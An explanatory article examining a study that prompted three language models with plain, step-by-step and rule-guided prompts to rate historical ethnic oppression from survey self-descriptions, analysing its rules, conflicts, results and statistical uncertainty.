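# Rule-guided prompts against stereotyping and recency bias in AI classification of social groups

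## What are the models asked to classify, and what is a rule-guided prompt?

In rule-guided prompting, a user asks an AI language model to classify something and includes explicit rules for what counts as evidence, how to read an ambiguous term, and when to give a high score. Researchers have used it to judge how societies have treated their ethnic groups. Suppose that a survey respondent living in Algeria answers a question about ethnic background with one word, "algérien". The model receives the country and the word, and must rate the historical oppression of that group in Algeria from 1 (little or none) to 5 (severe).

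Human coders gave this answer a 1, since people who describe themselves this way belong to the national majority. A model can easily give it a different score. It may stereotype, which here means assigning a group a status based on a general association (Algerians, colonialism, discrimination in Europe) instead of evidence about the case. It may show recency bias and give recent events more weight than a question about history warrants. Or it may misread the word. "Algérien" is a national label, a self-description by nationality alone, and from a respondent in France it would point to a minority.

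In *Assessing Historical Structural Oppression Worldwide via Rule-Guided Prompting of Large Language Models*, Tran, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave this task to three models and tested whether written rules improved the answers. Most of the team works at the University of Rochester, in fields from computer science to public health and obstetrics.

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. A user supplies text, called a prompt, and the model answers by continuing it. Anything it adds about the Algerian case beyond the prompt comes from patterns in its training text, which are a source of both useful history and stereotypes. The prompt in this study was "zero-shot", meaning that it described the task and the scale but included no sample respondents with their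 correct scores. A model therefore could not copy how the coders had scored a similar case.

### Why researchers want such scores

Health researchers already have measures of disadvantage, but many of them describe places and material conditions. England's official index, described in the housing ministry's (MHCLG) *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), ranks 33,755 neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents each on seven weighted domains: income and employment (22.5% each), education and health (13.5% each), and crime, access to housing and services, and living environment (9.3% each). The ministry combines 55 indicators, most of them from administrative data, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Unlocking and updating deprivation insights*. None of the domains covers ethnicity, and a member of a persecuted minority who lives in a prosperous neighbourhood gets that neighbourhood's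 rank. The ministry rules out direct comparison even with the indices of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which use different indicators, periods and sizes of area.

Tran and colleagues argue that indices of this kind treat income and employment as unrelated to identity and miss any discrimination that existing surveys and records do not capture. They intend their oppression score to complement such indices, not replace them.

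Census categories do not fill this gap, because each country draws them up for its own purposes. International census guidance, quoted in a UN Statistics Division paper on ethnicity statistics, lets countries measure cultural diversity by language, religion or ethnic group, depending on national circumstances, so two censuses may measure different things. Even a careful list fits one country's history. For example, American surveys now often include the category "Middle Eastern or North African", which would cover nearly everyone in Algeria. Broad categories also hide differences within a country. Tran and colleagues point out that "Asian" combines South, East and Southeast Asians despite wide gaps between them in disease risk and social position.

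The remaining option is to let people describe themselves. In *In your own words*, Wang, Saperstein and Pierson (2026) collected free-text and tick-box descriptions of identity from 1,004 people in the United States. 67% thought that their free text added important information about their race, and members of racial minorities had twice the odds of thinking so. Trained analysts usually have to read and code the answers by hand, which makes this approach impractical for very large or poorly funded surveys. A model that could do the coding would remove that obstacle. Avoiding hand-coding is also much of the attraction for Tran and colleagues, who consider it logistically impossible for most projects to encode every country's social structure by hand without experts from inside each country.

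The two uses of a model differ greatly, though. Wang and colleagues had a model check whether a response contained a given theme, such as a mention of food as part of one's culture, which anyone can verify by reading the response. An oppression score depends on history that a response like "Algérien" does not contain, so the model has to supply it. Short answers make this worse. When Wang and colleagues piloted their questions, people who weren't asked for two or three sentences tended to write very little, often a single word. The survey question behind the oppression scores did not include such a request, and many of the answers that Tran and colleagues discuss are one or two words long.

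### The survey and the sample

The responses come from a multilingual global survey on the non-medical effects of COVID-19. Its demographic section included the open question "How would you describe your ethnic background?", with versions in Italian, French, Spanish, Mandarin, Arabic, Hindi and American Sign Language. Participants also chose their country of residence from a list of more than 170, or wrote it in if it wasn't listed. Tran and colleagues rate each group in the country where the respondent lives, regardless of what the identity may mean in the country of birth. The difference can be large for migrants, who may belong to the majority in one country and a minority in the other.

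The researchers took 334 responses from this survey, across ten countries: 50 each from Australia and Brazil, 49 each from the United States and Puerto Rico (a US territory that they treat as a country), 43 from Canada, 35 from Algeria, 21 from Sweden, 14 from Palestine, 12 from Madagascar and 11 from Finland. They wanted a spread of regions, a mix of stable and conflict-affected places, and some areas with complicated histories of migration. The sample does have that spread, but Australia, Brazil, Canada, Puerto Rico and the United States supply 241 of the 334 responses, or 72%. It includes no country in South, East or Southeast Asia or on the African mainland south of the Sahara. In countries with only 11 or 12 responses, one or two odd answers can noticeably change the result.

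### The five levels

Tran and colleagues built the scale from the responses upwards. They read and clustered the answers with the help of several social theories, among them critical race theory and work on historical trauma, and arrived at five levels. In paraphrase:

1. **Little or no oppression.** The most privileged groups in their society. Its institutions, laws and culture were theirs from early on or absorbed them easily, and their ethnicity brings them no extra social or health risk.
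2. **Low.** The second most privileged groups. They assimilated with few obstacles and have broad access to resources, though they may meet occasional bias or tokenism.
3. **Moderate.** Groups in the middle. They have some access to institutional power but not full access, and they face recurring discrimination. They are often visible in some areas of life and under-represented in others.
4. **High.** Groups with a long history of institutional exclusion, such as colonisation, forced assimilation, segregation or legal discrimination. The law may have included them in part, but as subordinates with restricted rights, and the disadvantage often persists.
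5. **Severe.** The most oppressed groups in their society. Its main institutions actively shut them out, at least in the past, and they remain the likeliest to meet violence, discrimination and serious risks to health.

The scale is ordinal, meaning the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. A step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as a step from 4 to 5.

The scale is also mostly relative. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 rank a group against others in the same society, while level 4 describes a kind of history. A 5 in Finland and a 5 in Brazil both mean that a group is at the bottom of its own society, but they need not mean equal suffering. This matters when comparing scores between countries, as Tran and colleagues do.

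The two ways of defining a level lead to different answers for the respondent in Algeria. The list for level 4 includes colonisation, and Algeria's majority lived under French colonial rule. But that majority is now the country's dominant group (the group with the most institutional power), which fits level 1. The coders chose level 1, though a reader with only the five definitions could argue for level 4 without relying on a stereotype.

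### Who made the reference labels

To check whether a model's scores are right, Tran and colleagues compare them with reference labels, one human-assigned score for each of the 334 responses. They call these labels expert annotations. The annotators were student researchers with training in sociological methods and backgrounds in public health, political science and anthropology.

For each response, the students consulted academic publications, historical accounts and policy documents, and wrote a rationale with citations. They then shared sources, discussed the cases and agreed on a single level. They gave higher scores to Black Americans and Ashkenazi Jews, citing slavery, antisemitism and continuing structural violence, and lower scores to people who described themselves as English or European in the United States, Canada or Australia.

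Some labels depend on a guess about what the respondent meant. One person in the United States wrote only "Indian". The coders reasonably took this to mean an American with family origins in India and assigned a 2. They would have assigned a much higher score if they had taken it to mean Native American.

The study has no measure of agreement between coders, a limitation noted in the paper. Researchers usually have two or more people score the same responses separately, then calculate how often they agree, correcting for chance agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. Tran and colleagues relied on consensus, which can produce well-considered labels but leaves no record of how hard the cases were. That makes it difficult to say how closely a good model should match the labels. If two careful coders working alone would differ on one response in five, a model that differs from the labels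 equally often may be doing as well as a person.

### Three versions of one prompt

The three versions of the prompt share most of their text. Each has these parts, in this order:

1. A role for the model, "You are a knowledgeable cultural sociologist."
2. The respondent's country and self-description, written in the first person as if the respondent were speaking.
3. An instruction to give the number that best fits "my situation", with an explanation.
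4. The five-level scale, with its full definitions.
5. Additional instructions, in the step-by-step and rule-guided versions only.
6. A fixed format for the answer: a rating from 1 to 5, then the explanation.

The plain prompt, which Tran and colleagues call "vanilla", omits the fifth part but still contains some rules. In all three versions, the third part includes an instruction to base the response on the given definitions and not to infer additional factors beyond them. A model cannot follow this quite literally, because the definitions contain no facts about Algeria or any other country and the model has to find those somewhere. But the instruction still discourages loose association, so comparing the plain and rule-guided prompts measures the effect of adding more rules to a prompt that already has some.

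The step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompt adds an instruction to reason before answering. It is more specific than the usual "think step by step" because it lists three questions for the model to answer before choosing a level: whether the group has historically faced institutional oppression in the country, where it stood in relation to government, education and the legal system, and whether it suffered long-term structural disadvantage compared with dominant groups. This version also directs the model towards history and the country in question, but it contains no guidance for cases where the evidence is thin or the label is ambiguous.

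The rule-guided prompt puts six rules in the same place. They cover what counts as evidence, how to read national labels and mixed ancestry, and what a group's history must include to justify a score of 4 or 5. None of them requires written reasoning before the answer. The answer format puts the rating before the explanation, so if a model follows the format, its explanation cannot influence the rating, though it may still be a fair account of why the rating fits.

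Tran and colleagues ran all three prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, from Google DeepMind, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Scoring 334 responses with three prompts on three models produced 3,006 scores. The researchers sent each response separately so that one respondent's answer could not affect how the next was scored. They also set the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Repeated runs should then give the same or nearly the same score, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between two prompts to their wording.

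Tran and colleagues wrote the six rules to counter errors they found in preliminary experiments with simpler prompts, where the scores were inconsistent and often wrong. The models relied too heavily on recent events and general stereotypes, or scored a group with a history of oppression in much of the world as if it had the same history everywhere.

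## What do the six rules say, and how should each change an answer?

Tran and colleagues had two aims in adding rules to the prompt. They wanted scores that fit sociological theories of systemic oppression, and scores that researchers could compare across countries and languages. Here are the rules in paraphrase, with short names that are not part of the prompt:

1. The evidence rule. Judge only by historical and systemic factors. A group's cultural contributions, its economic success and the achievements of individual members don't count.
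2. The country rule. Don't assume that a group with a history of oppression in much of the world, such as Asian, Jewish or Latino people, has had the same experience everywhere. Judge its position in the respondent's country alone.
3. The national-label rule. Read an answer like "Canadian" or "Brazilian" as the country's dominant group, unless an added word points to a minority.
4. The mixed-ancestry rule. If someone reports both privileged and historically oppressed ancestry, lean towards the score for the oppressed part, especially where society has historically classified or treated people by that part.
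5. The no-evidence rule. Without evidence of structural disadvantage, give a low score. Don't infer oppression from general trends, recent events or stereotypes that have no basis in the country's long-term history.
6. The threshold rule. Give a 4 or 5 only to a group that institutions have long excluded from several major areas of life, such as housing, education and voting, with few efforts at inclusion. Consider a 3 for a group that has met discrimination but kept real access to education, jobs and civic life.

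The national-label and mixed-ancestry rules determine whose history the model should judge. The evidence and country rules and the ban on recent events and stereotypes limit which facts it may use. The threshold rule and the default of a low score guide how it turns those facts into a score. A careful human coder would probably apply the rules in that order, but the prompt lists them without specifying an order or which rule takes priority when two conflict.

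Three of the rules should mostly lower scores. The national-label rule assigns an ambiguous answer to the most powerful group in the country, the no-evidence rule makes a low score the default, and the threshold rule adds conditions for a 4 or 5. The mixed-ancestry rule explicitly raises scores. The evidence rule can also raise them, because it stops a model from treating a group's prosperity as proof that nobody oppressed it. The country rule can raise or lower scores. Tran and colleagues give the example of "Hispanic" respondents, whom a model should judge differently in Brazil and in the United States.

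For the respondent in Algeria who wrote "algérien", the answer depends almost entirely on the national-label rule. French colonization was long, institutional and located in Algeria, so the other rules all allow a model to count it and give a 4. Even with the national-label rule, the model has to give more weight to the dominant group's position since independence than to its position under the French, and no rule covers that weighting.

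The no-evidence rule could give a small minority that few people have written about the same low score as a privileged group. The student coders could look things up, but the models answered from memory, so "no evidence" in practice meant that a model had learned nothing relevant from its training text. The rule also doesn't specify whether "low" means 1 or 2.

### Three invented respondents

The next three respondents are fictional, and their scores only illustrate how the rules should work. All three live in the United States.

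The first respondent writes "American". The word covers both the descendants of enslaved people and the descendants of the people who enslaved them, so a model with the plain prompt has to guess or give a middling score. Under the national-label rule, the model should read the word as the country's dominant group, white Americans. They controlled the country's laws and institutions from early on, so the score is 1. If the respondent is Black and thinks of herself as American first, that score is wrong, and nothing in the prompt would reveal the mistake.

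Another respondent writes "Black American". The added word cancels the default, so the model has to rate Black Americans on their own history. Slavery, segregation and the denial of voting rights amount to long exclusion in several areas of life, so the threshold rule allows a 4 or 5 but doesn't determine which. To choose, the model would have to compare Black Americans with Native Americans, because the scale reserves 5 for the most oppressed group in a society. A strict reader could argue for a 3, because the threshold rule also requires that efforts at inclusion have been limited, and the United States has had strong civil-rights laws since the 1960s. Added words aren't always this clear. With "Italian American", the model must determine whether "Italian" indicates a minority in the relevant sense.

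The last respondent writes "half Black, half white". White ancestry alone would give a 1 and Black ancestry alone a 4 or 5, so a model without further guidance might average the two and answer 3. Under the mixed-ancestry rule, it should lean towards the oppressed part and answer 4, or perhaps 5 if "lean" means adopting the score for Black Americans.

### Where the instructions conflict

The upper levels of the scale are partly about the present, but the no-evidence rule bars inferences from recent events. How serious this conflict is depends on what the ban's final qualifier, "not grounded in the long-term history of systemic oppression", applies to. If it applies only to stereotypes, the rule excludes all recent events. If it also applies to trends and recent events, a recent event counts when it continues an old pattern.

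In September 2013, for example, a court in the Dominican Republic revoked the citizenship of Dominicans of Haitian descent whose ancestors had arrived since 1929. *Who Is Black, White, or Mixed Race?* (Telles and Paschel, 2014) mentions the ruling alongside the killing of 20,000 Haitians on the orders of the dictator Trujillo in 1937. A model scoring Haitian Dominicans in late 2013 would have had to ignore the ruling on the strict reading, but could have treated it as strong evidence on the looser one. The score might have been high either way because of the older history. But a group whose exclusion began only recently would get a low score on both readings, even if the scale's language about present-day barriers described it exactly. Neither the rules nor the scale includes a date that separates recent events from history.

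Money causes a similar problem. The scale defines level 1 partly by extensive access to society's resources and level 5 by little access, while the evidence rule excludes economic success. The two are compatible if "access" means what institutions allowed (who could own land, borrow money or enter a profession) and "success" means what people achieved. A minority that grew rich in trade while the law barred it from public office would then be scored on the legal barrier, not its wealth. This reading is sensible but hard to maintain under the threshold rule, which depends on whether a group has kept meaningful access to education and employment. The obvious evidence for that is how many of its members have degrees and good jobs. The exclusion is also one-sided, because a model may not use a group's wealth to argue for a low score, but no rule stops it from using a group's poverty to argue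 for a high one.

The rules' treatment of inclusion efforts can cause problems, as in the case of Brazil. Telles and Paschel report that Brazil guarantees collective rights to rural Black communities and has extended affirmative action to most of its public universities. The threshold rule seems to allow these policies to lower the score for Black Brazilians from a 4 to a 3, even though they came after centuries of slavery and exclusion. The ban on recent events doesn't prevent this, because it covers only evidence that a group is oppressed, not evidence that its situation has improved.

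The threshold rule also means that the most oppressed group in a fairly equal country might score no higher than 3. If level 5 meant only the most oppressed group in a society, every society would have a group at that level. The rule should therefore make scores easier to compare between countries, which was one reason for adding rules. But all three versions of the prompt include an instruction not to use factors beyond the definitions, and the number of areas of life from which a group was excluded is such a factor.

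### Mixed ancestry and the one-drop rule

The most direct conflict is between the mixed-ancestry rule and the country rule. Under the country rule, a model should judge a group strictly by its role in one country. Under the mixed-ancestry rule, it should lean towards the oppressed ancestry in every country, on the general grounds that many societies treat people of mixed ancestry as outsiders to the dominant group. The rule mentions national history only after the words "especially if", so the lean applies even where society never classified people that way. If the wording were "only if", the two rules would agree.

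Tran and colleagues link the rule to the American one-drop rule, a legal and social doctrine under which any trace of African ancestry made a person Black. States wrote it into law and used it to enforce racial boundaries in the Jim Crow era of legal segregation. Tran and colleagues cite it as a historical example of exclusion by ancestry and state that they don't endorse it. The distinction is fair, because a score for how a society treated people has to follow that society's own classifications, however unjust.

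They also acknowledge that the doctrine was specific to the United States, though they see similar forms of exclusion elsewhere. They write that in Brazil and other Latin American countries, people of mixed African ancestry may belong to less marginalised categories depending on their appearance, and still face discrimination. The prompt given to the models did not include this caveat.

Hypodescent is the assignment of mixed people to their lower-status group, and hyperdescent is their assignment to the higher-status group. Hypodescent was never universal. According to *Regimes beyond the One-Drop Rule* (2022), the one-drop rule spread across the United States fairly late, and some places had earlier recognised mixed heritage or given children the race of their father. South Africa had a separate category, "Coloured".

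There is good evidence that hypodescent persisted after the American laws ended, at least for some people. Khanna (2010), in *If You're Half Black, You're Just Black*, interviewed 40 Black-white biracial adults living in the South. Most thought of themselves as Black and attributed this to how others saw them. They said white people saw them as Black, while Black people were more likely to recognise their mixed background. Khanna chose the South partly because the one-drop rule has its roots there, so the interviews show hypodescent persisting where it would be most expected. Khanna later found, according to the University of Vermont's *passing black*, that Black-white biracial adults have considerable control over how they identify.

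Studies of perception give a less consistent picture. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Hypodescent Patterns* (Young, Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) pooled 55 results on how people categorise multiracial or racially ambiguous individuals. The pattern varied with the method, including whether participants saw a photograph or only read about someone's ancestry, and whether they could answer "multiracial". *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (Duke Today, 2023) describes research in which Black and biracial children categorised multiracial faces as white more often than as Black, and parents tended to show the same pattern as their children. However, the oppression score is about how institutions have treated people, and quick judgements of faces are weak evidence of that.

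A more serious difficulty is that hypodescent applied to only some ancestries, even in the United States. Alba (2021), in *The Surge of Young Americans from Minority-White Mixed Families*, notes that children of mixed white and Black parentage mostly became part of the African American population, while those of white and American Indian parentage were more likely to be absorbed into the white population. *Regimes beyond the One-Drop Rule* also reports hyperdescent for Native Hawaiians and Aboriginal Australians.

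For a respondent in Australia who reports English and Aboriginal ancestry, the mixed-ancestry rule points to a high score. The country rule does not necessarily point to a lower one, because the scale lists forced assimilation among the marks of level 4, and a society that classified Indigenous people's children as white may have oppressed them by doing so. The mixed-ancestry rule could therefore produce a reasonable score for a reason that has little to do with the one-drop rule.

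The American pattern is also changing. Since 2000 the US census has let people report more than one race, and Ventura and Flores, in *The “Rise” of Multiracials?*, judge that hypodescent is declining. *Regimes beyond the One-Drop Rule* uses a 2015 Pew Research Center survey and finds that most groups with two ancestries fall between their parent groups in socioeconomic status. Younger people with parents of different races are much more likely than older mixed-race Americans to identify with both. A middling score would describe mixed-race Americans' present position better than one leaning towards the oppressed side. This counts only partly against the rule, since the oppression score is about history and the evidence rule excludes economic success.

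### Colour and status in Latin America

The mixed-ancestry rule fits Latin America least well, and 99 of the study's 334 responses come from Brazil and Puerto Rico. Telles and Paschel analysed nationally representative surveys from 2010 and 2012, with about 4,000 people in Brazil and 3,000 each in Colombia, Panama and the Dominican Republic. Interviewers rated each person's facial skin colour on an 11-tone palette, which the person didn't see, and asked which racial category the person identified with.

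In all four countries, skin colour predicted the answer better than any other variable. Ancestry matters to some extent, because people resemble their ancestors, but someone with a Black parent can identify as non-Black without others seeing this as deception. In earlier research, a considerable share of self-identified white Brazilians reported African ancestry.

Social status, which here combines wealth and education, also mattered, but its effect differed by country. The last column of the table gives the predicted change from a low-status to a high-status person with the same medium-dark skin (6 on the palette) and otherwise average characteristics. *Mestizo* is a general term for mixed ancestry, often European and Indigenous, and *mulato* usually means European and African.

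| Country | Darkest-skinned people who identify as Black | Effect of high status on identification |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | about 80% | white rises from 12.3% to 20.8%, Black from 5.0% to 8.5% |
| Colombia | about 80% | *mestizo* rises from 68.5% to 77.2% |
| Dominican Republic | roughly 50–60% | *mulato* rises from 9.8% to 24.1% |
| Panama | about 90% | virtually none |

A woman in Brazil might write "white, with a Black grandmother". The mixed-ancestry rule moves her score towards the score for Black Brazilians. Under the country rule, a model with good knowledge of Brazil should give her a low score, because people like her often count as white there. Her appearance might show which score is right, but the prompt contains only her country and her words.

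A model that looks for the oppressed part of a respondent's ancestry has to guess which part that is when the respondent chose *pardo*, a Brazilian census category meaning roughly "brown". In the surveys, 48% of Brazilians chose it. Telles and Paschel argue that it includes people of African descent, people of mainly Indigenous origin, and some whom others may see as white.

These surveys measured how people identify, not how others treat them. Telles and Paschel also note that Afro-Latin Americans remain over-represented at the bottom of society, so a low score for a Brazilian of mixed ancestry isn't necessarily right. But the surveys do undermine the idea of one direction for every country, since even these four, which share a history of slavery and colonial rule, differ in who counts as Black.

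Health researchers treat hypodescent as one option among several. *A Mechanism-Driven Approach to Categorizing Multiracial Participants in Biomedical Research* (Forthal, 2025), commissioned by a committee of the US National Academies, lists seven main ways to categorise multiracial people. It argues that none is best for every purpose and that the choice should depend on how race is thought to affect the health outcome. Forthal suggests hypodescent for childhood adversity and other trauma, because these risks stem from disadvantage that accumulates over generations. For unmet psychiatric needs, Forthal suggests hyperdescent, because multiracial Americans get psychiatric treatment at rates similar to white Americans.

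The best argument for the mixed-ancestry rule is probably that the oppression score measures something close to disadvantage accumulated over generations. But the rule fixes how to categorise mixed respondents before anyone knows which health question the score will be used to answer. Forthal cites a study of men living with HIV in which researchers found a Black-white gap in experiences of stigma or not, depending on how they categorised multiracial participants. Anyone using rule-guided scores for a similar question would need to rescore the mixed respondents without the rule to check whether the result holds.

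## Did the rules bring the models closer to human coders?

The rules brought two of the three models closer to the human coders. With the six rules in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the reference label on 203 of the 334 responses, up from 172 with the plain prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 140 matches to 181, while GPT-4o mini went from 194 to 192. The results are from 2025, and the experiment can't show which rules made the difference.

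### Five ways to measure closeness

Tran and colleagues used five measures, which do not always give the same result. Suppose the coders scored five respondents 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a model scored them 1, 2, 2, 5 and 5.

- Accuracy is the share of exact matches. Here it is three out of five, or 0.6. A miss by one level counts the same as a miss by four.
- Mean absolute error is the average distance from the reference label, in levels. The model missed twice, by one level each time, so the error is 2/5 = 0.4. Lower is better.
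- Cohen's kappa is accuracy corrected for lucky agreement: (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). The coders used level 1 for 40% of people and the model used it for 20%, so by chance they would agree on level 1 for 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of people. Levels 2 and 5 also give 8% each and the others nothing, for a total of 24%. Kappa is then (0.6 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24), or about 0.47.
- Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 0.96 here, where 1 is perfect.
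- Spearman correlation does the same with ranks instead of scores, and is 0.89 here.

The correlations are the easiest of the five measures to score well on. A model that scored every group exactly one level too high would have a perfect correlation and an accuracy of zero. Mean absolute error and Pearson correlation treat the five levels as evenly spaced, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee, while Spearman correlation uses only their order.

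### The results

| Model | Prompt | Mean absolute error | Accuracy | Matches out of 334 | Kappa | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Plain | 0.509 | 0.515 | 172 | 0.374 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| | Step-by-step | 0.560 | 0.512 | 171 | 0.374 | 0.781 | 0.773 |
| | Rule-guided | 0.401 | 0.608 | 203 | 0.482 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain | 0.614 | 0.419 | 140 | 0.239 | 0.733 | 0.678 |
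| | Step-by-step | 0.749 | 0.353 | 118 | 0.190 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| | Rule-guided | 0.521 | 0.542 | 181 | 0.408 | 0.755 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4o mini | Plain | 0.461 | 0.581 | 194 | 0.448 | 0.801 | 0.814 |
| | Step-by-step | 0.497 | 0.536 | 179 | 0.398 | 0.819 | 0.836 |
| | Rule-guided | 0.446 | 0.575 | 192 | 0.440 | 0.820 | 0.831 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the rules consistently reduced error and improved alignment with the coders on all three models. Compared with the plain prompt, mean absolute error fell and both correlations rose for all three. But GPT-4o mini's error fell only from 0.461 to 0.446, a total of five levels across 334 responses, and its accuracy and kappa slipped. "Consistently" is therefore fair for Gemini and GPT-3.5, but the rules made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini.

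Tran and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4o mini is a small model built for efficiency, which may limit its grasp of nuanced sociological rules. But GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, gained the most, which is hard to reconcile with this. A simpler explanation that fits the table is that the rules help most where the plain prompt did worst. GPT-4o mini may already have been making many of the choices that the rules call for. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

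Their claim that models can approximate the coders' judgements "only when guided by structured, theory-informed prompts" holds up less well. With the plain prompt, Gemini's scores already had a Pearson correlation of 0.831 with the labels, higher than either of the other models achieved with the rules. GPT-4o mini with the plain prompt also matched more labels than GPT-3.5 with the rules. Even if the five-level definitions count as guidance, the experiment doesn't test the claim, because all three prompts include them.

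Gemini's correlation barely changed (0.831 to 0.852), while its exact matches rose by 31. Subtracting the same amount from every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so this is roughly the pattern to expect if Gemini already ranked the groups in about the right order and the rules mainly shifted its scores to the right level. The totals are not enough to confirm this. If this explanation is right, the rules changed Gemini's judgment of which groups societies had oppressed less than they brought its use of the scale into line with these coders'.

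### Large errors

Tran and colleagues also counted the answers that missed the label by two levels or more. GPT-3.5 had the most overestimates, with 33 answers two levels too high and 14 three levels too high. Gemini had 22 answers two levels too high and 2 three levels too high. GPT-4o mini had the most underestimates, with 13 answers two levels too low. All three models overestimated oppression more often than they underestimated it.

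These counts are out of 1,002, not 334, because the counts for each model pool three prompts and the counts for each prompt pool three models. For the step-by-step and rule-guided prompts, the counts of errors of two or more levels match the results table. Every wrong answer is off by at least one level, so the total distance from the labels minus the number of wrong answers gives the extra levels that come from these larger errors. With the step-by-step prompt, the three models together gave 534 wrong answers that were off by 603 levels in total, which leaves 69 extra levels. Tran and colleagues count 38 answers two levels too high, 7 two levels too low, 11 three levels too high and 1 three levels too low, which also add up to 69 extra levels. The rule-guided counts (10 answers two levels too high, 7 two too low and 7 three too high) add up to 31 extra levels, the same as in the table.

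The plain prompt led to between 25 and 33 large errors. There were at most 33 because the table implies 33 extra levels for that prompt, and at least 25 because Tran and colleagues found the fewest large errors with the rule-guided prompt, which had 24.

| Prompt (three models pooled) | Exact match | Off by one level | Off by two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 506 | 463–471 | 25–33 |
| Step-by-step | 468 | 477 | 57 |
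| Rule-guided | 576 | 402 | 24 |

The rules added 70 exact matches but removed at most nine large errors. They compare much better with the step-by-step prompt, which produced 57 large errors, than with the plain one. The pooled figures also don't show how the models differed. The extra levels fell from 8 to 3 on Gemini and from 14 to 7 on GPT-4o mini, but rose from 11 to 21 on GPT-3.5. With the rules, GPT-3.5 matched the human coders more often, but its errors tended to be larger.

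This fits poorly with the idea that the rules work by suppressing stereotypes. The rules were written to prevent mistakes like giving Algeria's majority a 4 instead of a 1, which is a three-level error. Large errors fell from about 3% of answers with the plain prompt to 2.4% with the rules. Some of the improvement may well come from less stereotyping, since a stereotype can also raise a score by a single level. But a one-level error can just as easily come from two sensible readings of the scale.

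### How much of the gain could be chance?

Tran and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but their published figures are enough to calculate rough ones. For tests of language models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n responses as √(p(1 − p)/n), if the responses are independent. For Gemini with the rules, that is √(0.608 × 0.392 / 334), or 0.027. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 56% to 66%.

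To compare two prompts, the simplest method squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. It gives these intervals for the change from the plain prompt to the rule-guided one:

| Model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +9.3 | +1.8 to +16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12.3 | +4.8 to +19.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.6 | −8.1 to +6.9 |

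The intervals are probably too wide in one respect. Both prompts were applied to the same 334 responses, and a response that is easy with one prompt is usually easy with the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the interval from the difference on each response, which removes much of the noise. If the correlation between the two prompts' results were 0.5, Gemini's interval would narrow to about +4 to +15.

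In another respect the intervals are too narrow, because the responses come from only ten countries and people in the same country often describe themselves in similar or identical words. A model that misreads "algérien" once will probably misread it every time, so 35 responses from Algeria contain less information than 35 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for clusters of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Here, intervals twice as wide would include zero for all three models. We can't tell which correction matters more without the score for each response. The gain on GPT-3.5 is probably real and the gain on Gemini fairly likely, while GPT-4o mini could have gained or lost several points without the change being detectable in this sample.

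None of these intervals covers variation between repeated runs. Tran and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove it, but according to *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), a study of how prompt design affects the coding of social science texts, that setting does not guarantee identical answers. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise, because doing so can change a model's behaviour and hide its uncertainty. At zero, a model that assigns a probability of 51% to a 4 and 49% to a 3 answers 4 every time, as does a model that is almost certain of a 4. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, lowering the temperature to zero triples the smallest achievable variance in the scores.

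Without a figure for agreement between the human coders, even a precise accuracy is hard to judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had three doctoral students trained in political science code texts separately, using the same codebooks as 13 language models and without discussing hard cases, so that agreement between a model and a person could be compared with agreement between two people. In *JEV versus LLMs*, a rerun of seven political science studies on newer models, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) report a kappa of 0.72 among three experts who independently labelled the sentiment of tweets. Gemini's best kappa was 0.482, but sorting a tweet as positive, neutral or negative is much easier than placing an ethnic group on a five-level scale of historical oppression, where careful coders working alone might not reach 0.72 either.

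### Which part of the prompt did the work?

The rule-guided prompt differs from the plain one by six rules. To separate their effects, researchers could run an ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its effect. Dropping each rule in turn would take six more prompts, or 2,004 more scores per model. Testing every combination would take 64 prompts and 21,376 scores. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Denney and DiGiuseppe put the standard price of GPT-6 Luna, a current low-cost model from OpenAI, at about two cents per thousand answers on a task where the model also rates countries from memory. The oppression prompt is longer and asks for an explanation, but even at twenty times that price, all 64 versions would cost about ten dollars.

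The threshold rule, which limits the use of 4s and 5s, could explain much of the result on its own. Because the models tended to overestimate oppression, almost any instruction that discouraged high scores would probably bring them closer to the labels, even if it did nothing about stereotypes or recent events. One way to test this would be to add a single sentence to the plain prompt advising the model to use 4s and 5s sparingly. If that worked as well as the six rules, there would be little reason to think the sociology in the other five had helped.

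Extra length is a less convincing explanation, because the step-by-step prompt is also longer than the plain one and produced fewer exact matches on all three models. But the step-by-step prompt also changes how the model answers, so it isn't a clean control. A better control would add neutral text of the same length as the rules.

Wording is harder to dismiss, because models can change their answers a lot when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared several equivalent versions of one prompt. Rearranging the clauses shifted the annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other phrasings, while substituting synonyms made little difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also reports substantial disagreement between answers to prompts with the same meaning, on both models tested. These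 figures measure shifts in annotations rather than changes in accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the gains of 9 and 12 points on Gemini and GPT-3.5. They do mean that results from one wording of each prompt are weak evidence for a conclusion about rules.

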